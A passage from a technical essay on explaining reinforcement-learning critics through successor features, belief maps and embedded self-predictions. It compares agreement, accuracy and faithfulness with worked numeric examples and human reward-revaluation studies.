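Reinke and Alameda-Pineda solve this by predicting how often each feature value will occur, instead of the sum of the values. In the example, the list for φ = 1, 2 and 3 is (0, 10, 0) for one policy and (5, 0, 5) for the other. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives the right values. This works for any reward that depends only on the features. The drawback is a longer list, which grows with the number of feature values much as the original table grew with the number of states.

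### One target per feature or one target for the sum

So far ψ has been the exact discounted sum. An agent has to learn it, and there are two common ways to train it. The vector temporal-difference loss compares whole lists:

L_vector = ½ ‖ φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ‖²

The scalar loss multiplies by the weights first and compares single numbers:

L_scalar = ½ [ r + γψ(s′, a′)·w − ψ(s, a)·w ]²

Let δ be the list of errors inside the vector loss. If r = φ·w, the error inside the scalar loss is δ·w. The scalar loss is therefore zero whenever the weighted errors cancel, even if some components of δ are nonzero and the vector loss is not zero.

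Suppose an episode is about to end with φ = (3, 5), w = (1, 1) and a reward of 8. The correct ψ is (3, 5). If the agent has learned (8, 0), the vector loss is ½(25 + 25) = 25, so training will continue to correct it. The scalar loss is already zero, because 8 + 0 = 8. The pairs (4, 4) and (100, −92) would also give zero scalar loss.

The initial value of ψ determines which of these the agent learns. If ψ is a table and w is fixed, each scalar update adds some multiple of w to ψ(s, a). With w = (1, 1), both components change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. Starting at (0, 0) leads to (4, 4), and starting at (6, 0) leads to (7, 1). With d features, the scalar loss determines only the component of each ψ(s, a) along w and leaves the components in the d − 1 orthogonal directions at their initial values.

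This freedom is harmless if the agent only needs values. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that their learning rule converges only up to an added function that contributes nothing to the reward sum, and they call such functions meaningless for reinforcement learning. But these functions matter a great deal in an explanation, because they change what the agent appears to expect. The lists (8, 0) and (3, 5) differ by (5, −5), which contributes nothing when w = (1, 1), yet they give incompatible accounts of what the agent expects. Carvalho and colleagues describe training with both losses at once, using the vector loss to make the values follow the structure of successor features.

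The vector loss determines ψ only if something else determines φ. *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (Chua, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the agent also has to learn φ, this loss can reach zero with features that carry no information. For example, with γ = 0.9, a network could output φ = 0.1 and ψ = 1 in every situation. The target is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1, which matches the prediction. In the paper's two-room maze, the successor features of different situations became almost identical under this loss.

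Even with fixed features, a neural network might not reach the minimum. Most methods treat the target as a constant when they adjust the weights, although it comes from the same network or a recent copy. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026) note that this shortcut generally has no convergence guarantee for nonlinear networks. Their alternative also accounts for how the target depends on the weights. In all five test domains, it reached the highest final return and lower Bellman residuals (the differences between predictions and their targets).

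They also prove that, under several assumptions, training approaches points where the slope of the objective is zero, though the error at these points can still be large. The proof assumes known rewards, finitely many states, weights that remain bounded, no ties between actions or policies in the limit, and a mild condition on the objective. It covers versions of the algorithm that pick tasks at random, while the main experiments used a version that learns tasks one after another.

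Random transitions cause another problem for this approach. The squared error for a single next state includes the random spread of the targets as well as the prediction error, so minimising it gives a biased answer. Shrirao and colleagues average the target over N next states sampled from the same starting point, which makes the bias shrink in proportion to 1/N. This is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a single recorded run.

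### Successor features learned through the value

Chua and colleagues wanted agents to learn successor features directly from images, without separate pretraining and without the collapse described above. Their network turns an image into 256 numbers and rescales them to length 1, which gives φ. A second part of the network takes the same internal description together with w and outputs a ψ of 256 numbers for each action. Training uses two losses:

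L_w = ½ [ r − φ(s′)·w ]²

L_ψ = ½ [ r + γ max over a′ of ψ(s′, a′, w)·w − ψ(s, a, w)·w ]²

The first loss changes only w. The second loss changes ψ and the image-processing layers that produce φ, and its target uses ψ from an older copy of the network. Chua and colleagues block the first loss from changing φ because, when rewards are rare, features near zero would predict almost every reward correctly.

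Both losses compare single numbers. The paper removes the vector loss and presents this as an advantage, since it leaves fewer settings to tune. Because the critic is defined as ψ·w, the reconstructed value always equals the critic's output, whatever the individual components contain. For each state-action pair, the value loss constrains only one of 256 directions. The rest depend on the initial weights, on how w changed during training, and on side effects of updates elsewhere in the network.

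In principle, a policy's values under several reward functions could determine ψ. If one policy has a value of 8 under w = (1, 1) and 3 under w = (1, 0), then ψ must be (3, 5). With 256 features, this would take 256 linearly independent weight vectors, and ψ would have to be the same for all of them. The agents in these experiments faced only two alternating tasks, and their network received w as an input, so it could produce a different ψ for each task.

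Chua and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method "ultimately produces true SFs", meaning successor features, and offer a proof that minimising their losses also minimises the vector loss. What the proof establishes is that the gradient of the scalar loss is the gradient of the vector loss projected onto w. In the notation above, and assuming that the features predict the reward exactly, the two gradients with respect to ψ(s, a) are

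vector: −δ

scalar: −(δ·w) w

If δ is zero, both gradients are zero, so true successor features minimise the scalar loss. But the scalar gradient can also be zero when δ is not. With w = (1, 1) and δ = (−5, 5), as in the case of (8, 0) and (3, 5), the scalar gradient is zero but the vector gradient is not. The argument shows that true successor features are one possible result of training, but not that training will find them.

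Most of their experiments measure reward. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most of the grid mazes, in a 3D building with four rooms and in simulated robot control. When slippery floors in two of the rooms replaced at least 30 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones, their method still learned the second task well, but the other successor-feature methods did not. These results don't test the individual components of ψ, because the agent chooses actions using only ψ·w.

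Two further tests concern ψ itself. In one, Chua and colleagues trained a small network to convert the learned ψ into the maze's exact successor representation, which it did with low error. However, each row of that representation depends only on the agent's position and heading, so any input from which the network can work these out would pass. Plain map coordinates would pass without being discounted sums, so the low error doesn't show that ψ is a discounted sum of future features.

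The other test computes rank correlations between ψ and the exact successor representation. After training, they average 0.32 to 0.34 across two mazes, each with a full and a partial view. Before training, they are 0.24 and 0.26 with the partial view and 0.11 with the full view. In one partial-view maze, the simple method reaches 0.32 and an agent with fixed random features reaches 0.29. A third agent, trained with the vector loss in addition to the other two losses, reaches 0.34 in that maze but only 0.29 in the other partial-view maze, where the simple method reaches 0.34. Only the vector loss directly trains ψ to predict feature sums. Since adding it doesn't consistently raise the correlation, the correlation is probably a poor measure of whether ψ contains those sums.

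A direct test would start the agent from a chosen state and action, let it follow its policy, sum the discounted φ along the way, and compare the total with ψ component by component. Chua and colleagues don't report such a test. They found that adding the vector loss made learning slower or less stable, which is a good reason to leave it out of an agent built to earn reward. Someone who wants an explanation could train a separate ψ with the vector loss, without letting that loss change the agent's own weights.

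In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) use the same two losses in environments that drift gradually, such as a simulated body whose mass changes every ten episodes. They keep several copies of the weights behind ψ, which change at different speeds and pull on one another, and find that stabilising ψ this way works better than stabilising Q-values. They also measure how much the agent draws on the fast and slow copies. This shows which timescales it relies on, but the individual components of ψ are still as loosely determined as before.

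### Choosing features means choosing an explanation

Barreto and colleagues remark that the linear-reward condition does not rule out any reward function, because the reward itself can be one of the features. If φ = r and w = 1, the condition always holds and ψ equals Q. The reconstruction is then exact, but the explanation only repeats the value it was meant to explain. An exact reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are informative.

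According to Carvalho and colleagues, researchers choose the features by hand in most work. The alternatives they list include learning features that help to rebuild the agent's observations or that predict the reward. Features learned by predicting reward can be accurate and still mean nothing to a person. Suppose that φ₁ counts coins, φ₂ counts keys, both have weight 1, and ψ = (3, 5). A network might instead learn the sum and the difference of the two counts, with weights 1 and 0. It would predict every reward equally well, but its ψ would be (8, −2). Any reversible mixing of the features has a set of weights that gives the same rewards, so training on reward prediction alone doesn't favor features that keep coins and keys apart. Training with the vector loss doesn't help, because (8, −2) is the correct discounted sum of the mixed features.

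In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) derives the best features for agents that will face unknown rewards later. He considers three kinds of future task: reaching a random goal, random rewards in every state, and a few random rewards scattered over the states. The same features are best for all three. When transitions are deterministic and γ is close to 1, these features are the leading eigenvectors of the sum of two matrices: the successor representation M over state-action pairs, and the matching matrix for the process run backwards in time. The leading eigenvectors are the patterns that the combined matrix stretches most. They capture long-range structure; for example, a feature's value might rise gradually from one end of a maze to the other.

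The result assumes that the agent stays close to a reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features. It also optimises performance over many possible rewards, whereas someone explaining a trained critic usually has one known reward and wants features with names. Another of his results shows that a low average training error doesn't identify the better feature set. For exact successor features, the Bellman residual of the reconstructed value is the reward error e, and Ollivier proves that its average size over his random tasks depends only on how many independent features there are, not on which ones they are.

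At the other extreme, one can start with concepts people already use, such as the pinned knight in Yau and colleagues' chess example. They suggested finding such concepts with concept activation vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that match human-labelled examples. The resulting list would be short and easy to understand, but only as reliable as the concept detector. If the detector often mistakes a blocked knight for a pinned one, the map predicts these mistakes along with the real pins.

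In chess, named concepts can also miss the reward. If the program receives 1 for winning and 0 at every other step, the exact weights are 1 for "won the game" and 0 for "knight pinned". A concept map could correctly predict a pin but attribute none of the value to it, because ψ·w assigns value to the concepts present when a reward arrives, not to the earlier events that helped bring it about. Without the concept "won the game", the linear-reward condition fails and the map would miss all of the value.

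Weights can be ambiguous too. If two concepts always occur together, such as "took a step" and "used a unit of fuel", a penalty of 1 could belong to either or be split between them. Each concept's share of the value would then be ambiguous, even though the predictions of both concepts would be well defined.

One can at least measure what a set of named concepts leaves out. Barreto and colleagues observed that the reward itself can be a feature, and so can the part of the reward that the named features don't explain. Adding the feature e = r − φ·w, with weight 1, makes the condition hold exactly. The extra component of ψ is then the discounted sum of everything the named features miss. This requires only one more prediction and replaces the loose bound with a figure for each state and action. For the taxi that tries to pick up an absent passenger, the named features contribute 5.94 and the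 extra component is −9, so the named features don't capture most of what makes this a bad move.

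## Agreement, accuracy and faithfulness

Adding the unexplained reward as an extra feature makes the reconstructed value exact. But a map with an exact total can still be wrong about where the agent will go, or play no part in how the critic works. The map's total, its forecast and its role in the critic are separate tests, and a map can pass one and fail the others.

### What each standard compares

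Let V(s) be the critic's output, H(s, s′) the entries of the list meant to explain it, R the rewards, and M(s, s′) the occupancies that the policy actually produces.

Agreement means that H(s)·R equals the critic's value V(s) for every state s. Yau and colleagues prove that this holds in the tabular case.

Accuracy means that H(s, s′) = M(s, s′) for every pair of states. This equation compares the list with the world and doesn't involve the critic.

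Faithfulness concerns how the critic arrives at V(s), so nobody can check it by comparing numbers at a single moment. Something has to change. Suppose the reward at each state s′ changes by Δ(s′). According to the map, the critic's value for s should change by

the sum over s′ of H(s, s′) × Δ(s′)

The map is faithful to reward changes if V(s) changes by this amount before the critic trains on s again. An experimenter could also change the predictions inside the critic or the data it trained on. A map might be faithful to one kind of change but not another, so a claim of faithfulness needs to specify the change.

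The chain of A, B and C, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 10 on leaving C, is enough to separate the standards. Faithfulness in this table means faithfulness to reward changes:

| Critic | Its value for A | Map's row for A | Map times reward | Agreement | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, training stopped early | 1.01 | 0.875, 0.45, 0.101 | 1.01 | yes | no | no |
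| Stored values, too high | 9.45 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | no | yes | no |
| Stored values, fully trained | 8.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | yes | yes | no |
| Multiplies a wrong row by the rewards | 5 | 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Multiplies the right row by the rewards and adds 2 | 10.1 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 8.1 | no | yes | yes |

The top row is the belief map after three episodes with a learning rate of 0.5. The 9.45 below it comes from the bias that double Q-learning is meant to reduce. Suppose B has two actions that both lead to C, so each is truly worth 9, but the critic's estimate for each is independently 6 or 12 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 12 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5. A's training target therefore averages 0.9 × 10.5 = 9.45, although the correct occupancies still give 8.1.

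In the bottom row, the critic adds a constant, as the output layer of a neural network might, so the reconstructed value is always 2 too low. But if the reward at C falls by 10, the critic's value falls by 8.1, exactly as the map implies.

A list can be accurate and also agree with the critic only if the critic is correct, because M(s)·R is the true value. When the critic is wrong, someone who wants to forecast the agent's behaviour should choose accuracy over agreement, while agreement is more useful for finding out why the critic is wrong, as with the blackjack agent trained on a small replay buffer.

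The fully trained critic's map passes both of the checks that compare numbers, but the critic consists of three stored values and doesn't use the map. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) make the same point about general value functions in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. The predictions can be correct for two actions and still fail to explain why an agent prefers one of them, because the agent may not use them.

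### Changing the reward at C

Suppose the critic and the map have both converged, and the reward at C then falls from 10 to 0. As with the earlier fall from 10 to 2, multiplying the map by the new rewards gives A its new value at once, here 0, while the critic still returns 8.1. Even when the agent reaches C and finds nothing there, the update changes only the entry for C. With a learning rate of 0.5, and with each state updated as the agent leaves it, the critic's values change like this:

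| Episodes since the change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5.57 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1.69 | 0.31 |

After five episodes without reward, A still has half of its old value. So the map isn't faithful to reward changes, even though it was accurate and agreed with the critic when the reward fell. To get the value of A, the critic looks up one number, which depends on C only through past updates.

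A defender of belief maps can reply that this is the wrong test, because the map is meant to explain where the 8.1 came from, and it came from C whatever reward C gives now. This reply fits the stated aim of Yau and colleagues, who set out to show what the agent learned in training, not the computations behind a Q-value.

The reply can be made exact because the update for H contains no rewards. If the full sequence of updates that trained the critic is run again with the same transitions, learning rates and next actions a*, but a different list of rewards R′, the new critic's values are H(s, a)·R′. The induction proof from the section on belief maps still applies. For example, the entry for C in the top row of the table of critics is 0.10125. If the reward at C had been 20 from the beginning, the critic's value for A would have been 2.025, and if it had been 0, the value would have been 0.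 A belief map is therefore faithful to a change in the rewards during training, as long as the change would not have changed the actions or a*.

The map records history, which becomes visible while the critic is relearning. After the third episode in the table above, the critic's value for A is 7.09, but the map gives 8.1 with the old rewards and 0 with the new ones. The map matches the critic again if it counts visits to C before and after the reward change separately. The entries for C in A's row are then 0.709 for old visits and 0.101 for new ones, and 0.709 × 10 + 0.101 × 0 = 7.09.

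This is a good defence, but it supports less than Yau and colleagues sometimes suggest. They describe their aim as inferring the agent's "implicit estimate" of the probability of each future state, but a table of stored values contains no such estimate. They also warn that a faulty map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, which might lead people to make harmful corrections or hold the wrong party accountable. They say this error could happen with a deep Q-network but that their proofs rule it out for table-based Q-learning. The proofs rule out a gap between the reconstructed value and the Q-value, but they rule out a wrongly attributed intention only if "intention" means nothing more than the training history.

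Passing the reward-change test wouldn't prove that a critic uses a map, either. An agent with stored values could keep a record of its past steps and replay them in the background. After finding C empty, it could replay C, then B, then A with a learning rate of 1, and all three values would drop to 0 without the agent visiting A again. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* uses a reward-change task with 24 people to test whether replay supports later choices in this way. In an artificial agent, the experimenter can switch replay off before measuring the value.

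### The same test on people

Psychologists use reward changes to find out how people store values, since they can't inspect a person's critic directly. Carvalho and colleagues describe the best-known example, a 2017 study by Momennejad and colleagues that compares three kinds of learner. The first stores a value for each state. The second stores a successor representation and the rewards, and multiplies them when it needs a value. The third stores the rewards and a model of which state follows which, and works out values by stepping through the model.

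Participants saw two sequences of three pictures, one ending in a high reward, say 10 dollars, and the other in a low one, say 1 dollar. In the next phase, each sequence began at its middle picture. In some games the two final rewards had swapped places. In others the rewards stayed where they were, but each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture. Participants then said which starting picture they preferred. Both changes made the previously worse starting picture the better one, but participants had not seen either starting picture since the change.

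A learner with stored values should keep its old preference in both cases. A learner with a successor representation should switch after the reward change, because its row for the starting picture still lists the right final picture and the new reward is known. After the transition change, that row is out of date, so the learner makes the wrong choice. A learner with a step-by-step model should switch in both cases.

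The analysis covered 58 people, who each played 20 games. They adjusted their preferences after both kinds of change, but significantly more after the reward change. In control games, where nothing changed, their preferences stayed about the same. A successor representation alone would have produced no adjustment after the transition change, so Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine it with a step-by-step model.

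Another possible explanation is that people use only a step-by-step model but learn new rewards faster than new transitions. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 88 people chose routes through the rooms of a castle. It added a new kind of change, in which a large reward appeared in a room that participants had learned to avoid. Because only a reward changed, a step-by-step learner should adapt as well as it does to any other reward change. A successor representation learned under the old policy has an occupancy close to 0 for that room, and it multiplies occupancy by reward to compute value, so the large reward adds almost nothing.

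| What the learner stores | Rewards swap | Transitions swap | Reward appears in an avoided room |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value for each state | doesn't adjust | doesn't adjust | doesn't adjust |
| Successor representation and rewards | adjusts | doesn't adjust | doesn't adjust |
| Step-by-step model and rewards | adjusts | adjusts | adjusts |

People did about as badly with the avoided room as with changed transitions, and significantly worse than with an ordinary reward change. This was evidence for a successor representation over the alternative.

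A later, much larger experiment complicates the earlier findings. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a virtual bar or apartment. Participants first learned the best of four routes through ten states. They then experienced a change that affected only the later part of the routes, and finally chose again from the start, without feedback. The analysis included only people who had learned the best route in every condition.

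Among the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, the estimated odds of adjusting were over a thousand times higher after a reward change than after a transition change. After the transition change, they switched routes no more often than in the control condition. Both results fit a successor representation even better than the 2017 results did. But they adjusted as well to a reward in a place they had avoided as to an ordinary reward change, which a successor representation learned under their own policy doesn't predict.

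Musial and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a successor representation that counts the visits someone would make by choosing at random. Suppose there are two rooms and a person always picks the left one. Ignoring discounting, the right room has an occupancy of 0 under that person's own policy and 0.5 under a random one. A new reward of 45 in the right room would therefore add nothing to the value under the person's own policy, but 22.5 under the random one. Models of this type fitted the choices somewhat better than a step-by-step model that learns rewards faster than transitions. People also answered faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds) than after reward changes (576 milliseconds), which is hard to reconcile with stepping through a model. But Musial and colleagues chose the random-policy explanation after seeing the data, and say they can't clearly distinguish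 it from the step-by-step model.

Their simulations show that this test can give the wrong result for artificial agents. An ordinary successor-representation learner showed the expected pattern only when it discounted the future heavily. With weak discounting, it failed to adjust after any of the changes, including ordinary reward changes, so an agent can use a map for every decision and still fail the test. An agent can also pass without a map, since a step-by-step learner that picked up rewards faster than transitions did better after reward changes than after transition changes.

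### A critic that has to use its predictions

The designer of an artificial agent can avoid this guesswork by building the critic so that it has no other way to reach a value. Lin and colleagues do this in their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model. One neural network takes a state and an action and predicts a list of general value functions, Q_F(s, a), for features that people have chosen, such as the damage that a type of soldier does to an enemy base. A second network, C, turns the list into the critic's value:

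Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

The second network receives only the predictions, so two actions with identical predictions must have identical values. "Self-prediction" refers to the design being circular. The agent picks the action with the highest Q, and the predictions describe what will happen if it keeps picking actions that way.

The two networks have separate losses. Let F be the features observed on a step and a′ the best next action, and let a minus sign again mark an older copy of a network:

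L_F = ‖ F + γQ_F⁻(s′, a′) − Q_F(s, a) ‖²

L_C = [ r + βQ⁻(s′, a′) − C(Q_F(s, a)) ]²

Here β is the discount factor for rewards and γ the one for features, though Lin and colleagues set them equal in each experiment. L_F changes only the network that makes the predictions, and L_C changes only C. This separation matters for the explanation because, if L_C could also change the predictions, training could turn them into whatever numbers best fitted the reward, much as the scalar loss leaves most of ψ undetermined. L_F is the vector loss, so it trains each prediction towards its own feature.

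The critic is faithful to changes in its predictions. If an experimenter alters an entry of Q_F, the value changes by an amount that C determines. The critic may not be faithful to changes in reward, because what C has learned about rewards is also stored.

*A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods* uses the simplest kind of combining step, in which a state's value is its row of M multiplied by learned weights w. After a prediction error δ in state s, the weight for each state s′ changes by αδM(s, s′). Suppose that in the chain w starts at (0, 0, 10), the reward at C drops to 0, and the agent then visits C once with a learning rate α of 1. The error is −10 and C's row of M is (0, 0, 1), so the last weight drops to 0. The value of A becomes 0.81 × 0 = 0 without another visit to A, so this critic passes the reward-change test.

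A lookup table could replace the weights. If the only feature is "leaving C", the predictions are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. The table stores a value of 8.1 under 0.81, 9 under 0.9 and 10 under 1. When the agent finds C empty, only the entry under 1 changes, so A keeps its value of 8.1, as it would with an ordinary critic. The value still depends on the predictions, but the table uses them only as labels. A neural network could behave like the weights, like the table or like something in between.

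Lin and colleagues prove convergence for a critic that uses this kind of lookup table, so the example isn't artificial. They divide the possible lists of predictions into finitely many cells and store one value in each. The features must be rich enough that whenever the updated predictions for two state-action pairs fall into the same cell, the same updated value is correct for both. Under this condition and the usual ones for Q-learning, the policy converges to the best one and the predictions come as close as desired to the correct sums, provided the interval K between refreshes of the older copies is long enough. They leave open whether a similar result holds for K = 1, which would correspond to ordinary Q-learning.

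Two steps of the proof look incomplete. The proof treats the best policy as unique, but if two actions are equally good, small errors could keep switching the agent between them, and the predictions would have no fixed target. It also assumes that a single finite K is long enough in every interval. If transitions are random, an unlucky run of any fixed length will eventually occur, so this step seems to need a further argument.

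### How well the design works

Lin and colleagues tested the model on three tasks, with ten training runs for each agent. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, and the features include the spacecraft's distance from the goal, its tilt and whether it lands safely. Cartpole is the balancing task that Yau and colleagues also used. Tug of War is a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built inside StarCraft II. Two players buy military buildings for a top and a bottom lane, sometimes choosing from thousands of possible purchases, and each tries to destroy one of the opponent's bases. The reward is 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

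Computing the value only from human-chosen features didn't hurt performance. In Lunar Lander and cartpole, the ESP agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary deep Q-networks. In Tug of War, an ESP agent with 17 features won almost every game against its training opponent. A network with the same 17-unit middle layer but no training on the features consistently failed to learn. Lin and colleagues suspect that the narrow layer made learning too hard for this network, which would mean that the features made the task easier.

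They also checked how accurate the network's predictions were by running the current policy many times from a set of test states, adding up the discounted features and comparing the totals with the predictions. They plot the mean squared errors and describe them as small by the end of training. In cartpole, the error first rises and then falls, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost immediately and its future is easy to predict.

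This check is necessary because a critic's values can be right even when its predictions are wrong. Suppose the predictions for "leaving C" are all half what they should be, at 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. A combining weight of 20 instead of 10 still gives 8.1, 9 and 10. The error would not show in the agent's rewards, but a person reading the predictions would see numbers half the correct size. An average error can also hide a large error in one feature, and how much an error matters depends on the combining step. In Taxi, where a delivery is worth 20, an error of 0.05 in the predicted deliveries changes the value by 1, which equals the penalty for an extra step.

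### Dividing credit between predictions

If C is a weighted sum of the predictions, explaining a preference works as it does for belief maps. The differences between the two actions' predictions, multiplied by the weights, add up to the difference in value. A neural network has no fixed weight for each prediction, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. They move in a straight line from the predictions of the worse action to those of the better one, in 30 steps, and measure how sensitive C is to each prediction along the way. The average sensitivity serves as the weight. The products again add up to the full difference, apart from a small numerical error, and Lin and colleagues call an explanation with this property sound.

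Soundness in this sense is agreement applied to a difference between two values. It doesn't determine how much each prediction contributed. Suppose C multiplies two predictions, which are (3, 2) for the preferred action and (1, 1) for the other, so the values are 6 and 1. The average sensitivities are 1.5 and 2. Multiplying these by the differences in the predictions, 2 and 1, gives credits of 3 and 2, which add up to the difference of 5. But resetting only the preferred action's first prediction to 1 lowers its value by 4, and resetting only the second lowers it by 3. These losses add up to 7 because each prediction matters more when the other is high, so no division of the 5 can match both.

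The same caution applies to the shortened explanations that Lin and colleagues produce when there are many features. These explanations keep just enough of the largest positive contributions to outweigh all the negative ones. If the positive contributions are 5, 3 and 1 and the negative ones add up to −4, the short version keeps only the 5. With a nonlinear C, this doesn't guarantee that the agent would still prefer the action if the other advantages disappeared.

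The explanations turned up some plausible flaws in the agent. In one cartpole state, the cart is near the right-hand edge and the agent pushes left, which the explanation attributes mainly to the cart's position. When Lin and colleagues mirrored the state, putting the cart near the left-hand edge, the agent still pushed left, towards failure, and the explanation attributed this to the angle of the pole instead. They infer that the agent hasn't learned how dangerous the left edge is, and presume that it rarely saw such states in training.

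In one Tug of War game, a large enemy force attacks the bottom lane. The agent has 1,500 units of currency, enough to defend itself, but buys a single building and loses. The explanation shows that the agent valued future damage in the top lane more highly than the defence of the bottom one. The agent had not faced this opponent before, and on further analysis Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack during training.

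### Agents with known intentions

Diagnoses like these sound convincing, but so did Yau and colleagues' two cartpole explanations, which favoured opposite pushes in the same state. A reviewer of their paper asked how anyone could confirm or refute such interpretations, and proposed two ways. Researchers could build an agent with an intention known in advance and compare that intention with the map, or use what the map reveals to change the agent's behaviour. The reviewer wasn't sure how the comparison would work, since the map also comes from training.

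For belief maps, a known intention would have to mean a known training history. Suppose two equally long routes lead to the same reward, one through a left-hand square and one through a right-hand square, and the agent trains only on the left-hand route. The map should put all its weight on that route. With tables, this mostly checks that the code is correct. With neural networks, it would test the map's faithfulness, because the map's network and the critic's network can diverge, and any weight on the right-hand square would measure the error.

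An intervention to test the map has to change the training data, because the agent never uses the map itself. H(s, a)·R′ predicts the value that the critic would have reached with different rewards R′. An experimenter could pick a state with a large entry in the map, change its reward in the stored data, repeat the same updates and compare the new critic with the prediction. For the blackjack agent, one could replace the unrepresentative hits in the buffer and see whether the agent no longer sticks too early.

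The ESP model allows more direct interventions, because changing a prediction changes the value and possibly the action. Lin and colleagues also use it to make recommendations that others can test, namely more training near the left edge in cartpole and more varied opponents in Tug of War. If their diagnoses are right, this training should correct the agent's choice in the mirrored state and in the lost game, and shrink the contributions they blamed.

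A critic that multiplies a stored M by weights is another kind of agent whose workings are known in advance. An experimenter could hide M, give a fitting method only the critic's values, and compare the map the method produces with M.

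## Whether a belief map can be recovered from values alone

Testing whether a method can recover a hidden M from the critic's values is fair only if those values determine M. Yau and colleagues argue that they don't, and that nobody can produce this kind of explanation for an agent already trained in the usual way, so they train the map alongside the critic.

### Two routes worth 2

The example has three states and no discounting. From the start state s₀, action a₀ leads to an upper state s₁ and action a₁ leads to a lower state s₂. Neither move earns a reward. In s₁, a₀ earns 2 and a₁ earns 1. In s₂, a₀ earns 1 and a₁ earns 2. The episode then ends. The best plan through either state earns 2, so a fully trained critic gives s₀ a value of 2.

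The argument goes like this:

1. The explanation has to state which future states the agent expects to reach.
2. In this environment, two optimal policies pass through different states.
3. The value of s₀ is 2 under both.
4. Someone who sees only the 2 must give the same explanation for both agents, and so must be wrong about at least one.

Yau and colleagues' theorem covers any environment with more than one optimal policy. They conclude that no post hoc interpretation is guaranteed to be right in such environments, or in general. They add that this rules out predicting an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar Q-values.

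The trained deep Q-network of Yau and colleagues came close to the same situation in one Taxi state, where it valued south at 14.9908 and west at 14.9858, with each action leading to a different route. The agent didn't discount rewards, so five ordinary steps followed by a delivery are worth exactly 15. If both routes are truly worth 15, each estimate is off by more than the 0.005 difference between them. The agent goes south, but a little more training could easily have made it go west.

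### What the example leaves out

One reviewer of Yau and colleagues' paper made two points that seem right. The first is that the proof is a single counterexample, so it shows that recovery sometimes fails but not that it always does. The second is that even this weaker result casts doubt on post hoc explanations of this kind.

The example also uses only one of the critic's values, although a Q-learning agent has a Q-value for each action in each of the three states. Someone who knows all of these values and where the actions lead can fill in the whole map. The row for a₀ in s₀ has one visit to a₀ in s₀ and one to a₀ in s₁, because a₀ is the better action in s₁. The row for a₁ in s₀ has one visit to a₁ in s₀ and one to a₁ in s₂.

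Only the agent's action in s₀ is still missing, and a belief map doesn't contain that either, since it has a separate row for each action. The action depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it always picks the first of the tied actions, it takes the upper route. If it picks between them with equal probability, s₁ and s₂ each have an expected occupancy of 0.5.

Ties do affect the rows for earlier states. Suppose a state with a single action comes before s₀. Its value is also 2, but its row depends on which of the tied rows the updates copied during training. The row could show the 2 as coming from the upper reward, the lower reward or a mixture of both.

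### More unknowns than equations

Values alone don't determine a belief map, even when there is only one optimal policy. Agreement gives one equation for each state-action pair, H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a), but the row H(s, a) has an unknown entry for every state-action pair, or 3,000 unknowns in Taxi.

This count exaggerates the freedom, because the rows of a true occupancy map have to fit together. They all follow from one policy and one set of transition probabilities. If the policy is known and the critic is exact, each pair must satisfy

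Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads from s to s′. With n states, each pair has n − 1 free probabilities, since they must add up to 1. There is still only one equation for them.

Suppose that state X has one action, which earns nothing and can lead to three states worth 10, 5 and 0. With γ = 0.9, X has a value of 4.5 if the agent always goes to the state worth 5, which then has an occupancy of 0.9. X also has a value of 4.5 if the agent is equally likely to go to either of the other two states, which then have occupancies of 0.45 each. If every state has only one action, there is only one policy, so this ambiguity does not come from ties between policies.

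Training on more reward functions adds equations for the same transition probabilities. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a finite environment, given exact Q-values and known policies, as many reward functions as states are enough to determine these probabilities for almost all choices of rewards. If each action can lead to only N known states, N − 1 reward functions are enough. But with only one reward function and four or more states, some environments have transitions that can't be determined even from the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor.

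Knowing only which actions are best reveals even less. According to *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026), different transition probabilities can produce exactly the same best actions in every state for every possible reward on state-action pairs. If every state has two actions and every transition has nonzero probability, the alternatives near the true probabilities form a family with half as many dimensions as the set of all possible transition tables. Knowing the values for enough rewards would distinguish these alternatives, because any two of them give different values for at least some rewards.

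### Working out the next state from its value

Without randomness, there are far fewer possibilities, because each action leads to one of n states. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the Bellman equation to

V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

and looks for the state with that value. In the chain of A, B and C, a fully trained critic has the values 8.1, 9 and 10. For A, the formula gives 8.1 / 0.9 = 9, which is the value of B. For B it gives 10, the value of C, and for C it gives (10 − 10) / 0.9 = 0, which is the end of the episode. This recovers every transition, and the full table of occupancies follows. The only other information needed was the rewards, the discount factor and the fact that nothing is random.

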